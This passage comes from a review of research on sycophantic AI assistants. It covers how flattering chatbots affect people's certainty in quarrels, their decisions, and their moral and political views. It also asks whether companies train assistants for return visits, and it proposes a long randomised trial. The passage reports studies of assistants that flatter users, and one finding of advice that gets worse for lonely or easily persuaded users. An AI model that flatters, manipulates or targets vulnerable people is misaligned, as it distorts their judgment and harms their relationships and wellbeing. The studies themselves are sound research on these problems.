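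| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, first version | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, second version | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Their own quarrel | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for people's own quarrels, but the endorsing AI still made them feel 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those with the endorsing AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those with the critical one. Telling people that the reply came from a person instead of an AI made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

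Participants also preferred the endorsing version. They rated its answers 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more and, in the first and third experiments, said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They often described it as objective or fair.

The experiments had no neutral AI for comparison, so some of the difference may come from the critical AI making people doubt themselves rather than from the endorsing AI making them more certain. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as endorsement.

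Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include an AI that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one of their studies, 1,099 people used either a sycophantic AI or a neutral one to think through conflicts. The sycophantic AI didn't make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral one did. These outcomes differ somewhat from those Cheng and colleagues measured, but the result suggests that criticism from the AI accounts for part of the effect in that earlier study.

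Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those in the AI groups discussed personal matters with the same assistant every other day. Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic one had no significant effect on people's intellectual humility or how favourably they compared themselves with the average person. It did narrow the gap between their inclination to ask friends and family for advice and their inclination to ask the AI, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. People who used the sycophantic version were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with others. Over three weeks, flattery seems to have affected whom people wanted to ask for advice more than how they saw themselves.

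### Flattering advice that moderates people

The strongest evidence against the worry about reinforcement comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In the study, 1,500 people made a series of decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. They first said which way they were leaning. Before making their final choice, some talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to a more sycophantic version and some to none.

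The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving people 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. But people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they talked to it than if they had no chat. On tasks with right answers, people's accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap between the two groups.

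One-sided advice can still give people more new reasons against their view than for it, because they already know most of the arguments for their own side. Suppose someone leaning towards an investment has thought of four reasons to make it and none against. The chatbot lists five reasons for it, including those four, and three against. The list favours the investment, but it adds one new reason for it and three against.

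The more sycophantic version cancelled the benefit, leaving people's choices about as far apart as if they hadn't talked to a chatbot. Sycophancy pushed people towards their initial leanings, but the information in ordinary advice had a stronger effect in the opposite direction. The ordinary chatbot also made people less predictable in one sense, because their initial leanings became a poorer guide to their final choices.

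The tasks were new to people, who had little invested in their first answer. Someone who has been angry with a sister for ten years may listen to the five arguments and skip the three. Conlon and Schwardmann also measured choices right after the conversation, so we don't know how people would have decided a month later without the chatbot.

In another experiment, described in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) recruited 557 people for a classic task in which people try to discover a hidden rule and tend to test only examples that fit their guess. Conlon and Schwardmann describe the result as evidence that AI may strengthen this tendency. An assistant that offers only examples that fit a wrong guess gives people no reason to revise that guess, unlike one that mentions a few counterarguments.

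### Moral and political views

Chatbots instructed to change people's views can do so. In Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 people rated how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9. A chatbot then argued for a lower rating if theirs was above the midpoint and a higher one if it was below. Ratings that started low rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, and had reached 4.7 two weeks later. Those that started high fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were down to 6.8 after two weeks. Ratings of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed.

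The size of the effect is uncertain because of the study's design. Unusually high or low ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, and the chatbot was pushing them in the same direction. The comparison ratings averaged close to the middle, so similar movements from above and below could have cancelled out in the average. Teng and colleagues say that further checks ruled this out, but the study is small and needs repeating.

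Other experiments found that people readily accept a chatbot's moral arguments, at least for the moment. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 32% of participants reversed their judgement on one version of a dilemma about sacrificing one life to save others, and 37% did so on another version. The study didn't test whether the same arguments from a person would have worked as well. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that advice on such a dilemma influenced people even when ChatGPT gave no reasons.

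The evidence on politics is mixed. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues tested four language models on four political topics with 3,285 people. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, standard models had no effect on people's attitudes, but models explicitly instructed to agree or disagree sometimes did. This fits their own finding that an ordinary assistant's sycophancy matters less than deliberately exaggerated sycophancy.

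Chat assistants can also weaken false beliefs. Teng and colleagues describe experiments by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. A system that only told people what they wanted to hear couldn't have done that. But the researchers had set out to correct those beliefs, and an assistant rewarded for approval might not keep arguing against them.

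People seem to act on what chatbots tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. None of these experiments shows that flattery from an ordinary assistant makes people more attached to their opinions months later.

### Do companies train for return visits?

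No major developer seems to have said publicly that it trains a general-purpose assistant to bring users back. The best evidence that any does is OpenAI's statement that it considers usage patterns when testing new versions. OpenAI doesn't say which patterns, how much they count or whether they include people returning the next week. Williams and colleagues cite work by Irvine and colleagues as a documented case of retraining a chatbot on what happens when people use it, so any company could use the method.

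Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to reduce sycophancy, because it makes people want to come back. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people choose between a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, so people may like about as much flattery as they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear rise in sycophancy over time, which counts against the idea that companies are competing to flatter people. According to Fortune (2026), none of the companies whose models Cheng and colleagues tested commented directly on their study.

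Even if companies did select for return visits, they couldn't tell from those visits whether people benefited. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long trial in which an AI that tried to build a relationship with its users improved their mood during conversations. The benefit faded with repeated use, and their long-term wellbeing didn't improve. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-week study of 981 people by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. Those who chose to spend more time with a chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it, although loneliness may have led people to use it more.

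### Finding out with real users

A developer could settle much of this question by training two versions of the same assistant, one with users' ratings as a reward and one without, and randomly assigning people to use one of them or no assistant for six months. Everyone would first give their opinions on factual, political and personal questions, including some about quarrels described from only one side. They would then answer similar questions every month without the assistant. If the opinions of the group with the approval-trained version strengthened in their initial direction more than those of the other two groups, training on approval would have reinforced what people already thought. With about 800 people in each group, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups would be twice its standard error.

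That average could hide the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found. To look for it, the developer would send both versions the same questions with different user histories, including those of people who seem lonely, dependent or easily persuaded, and check whether the advice got worse for those users.

It is easier to find out whether companies select for flattery, because the records already exist. A developer that has tested many versions of its assistant on users could grade both versions in each past test for sycophancy and count how often the more sycophantic one won.
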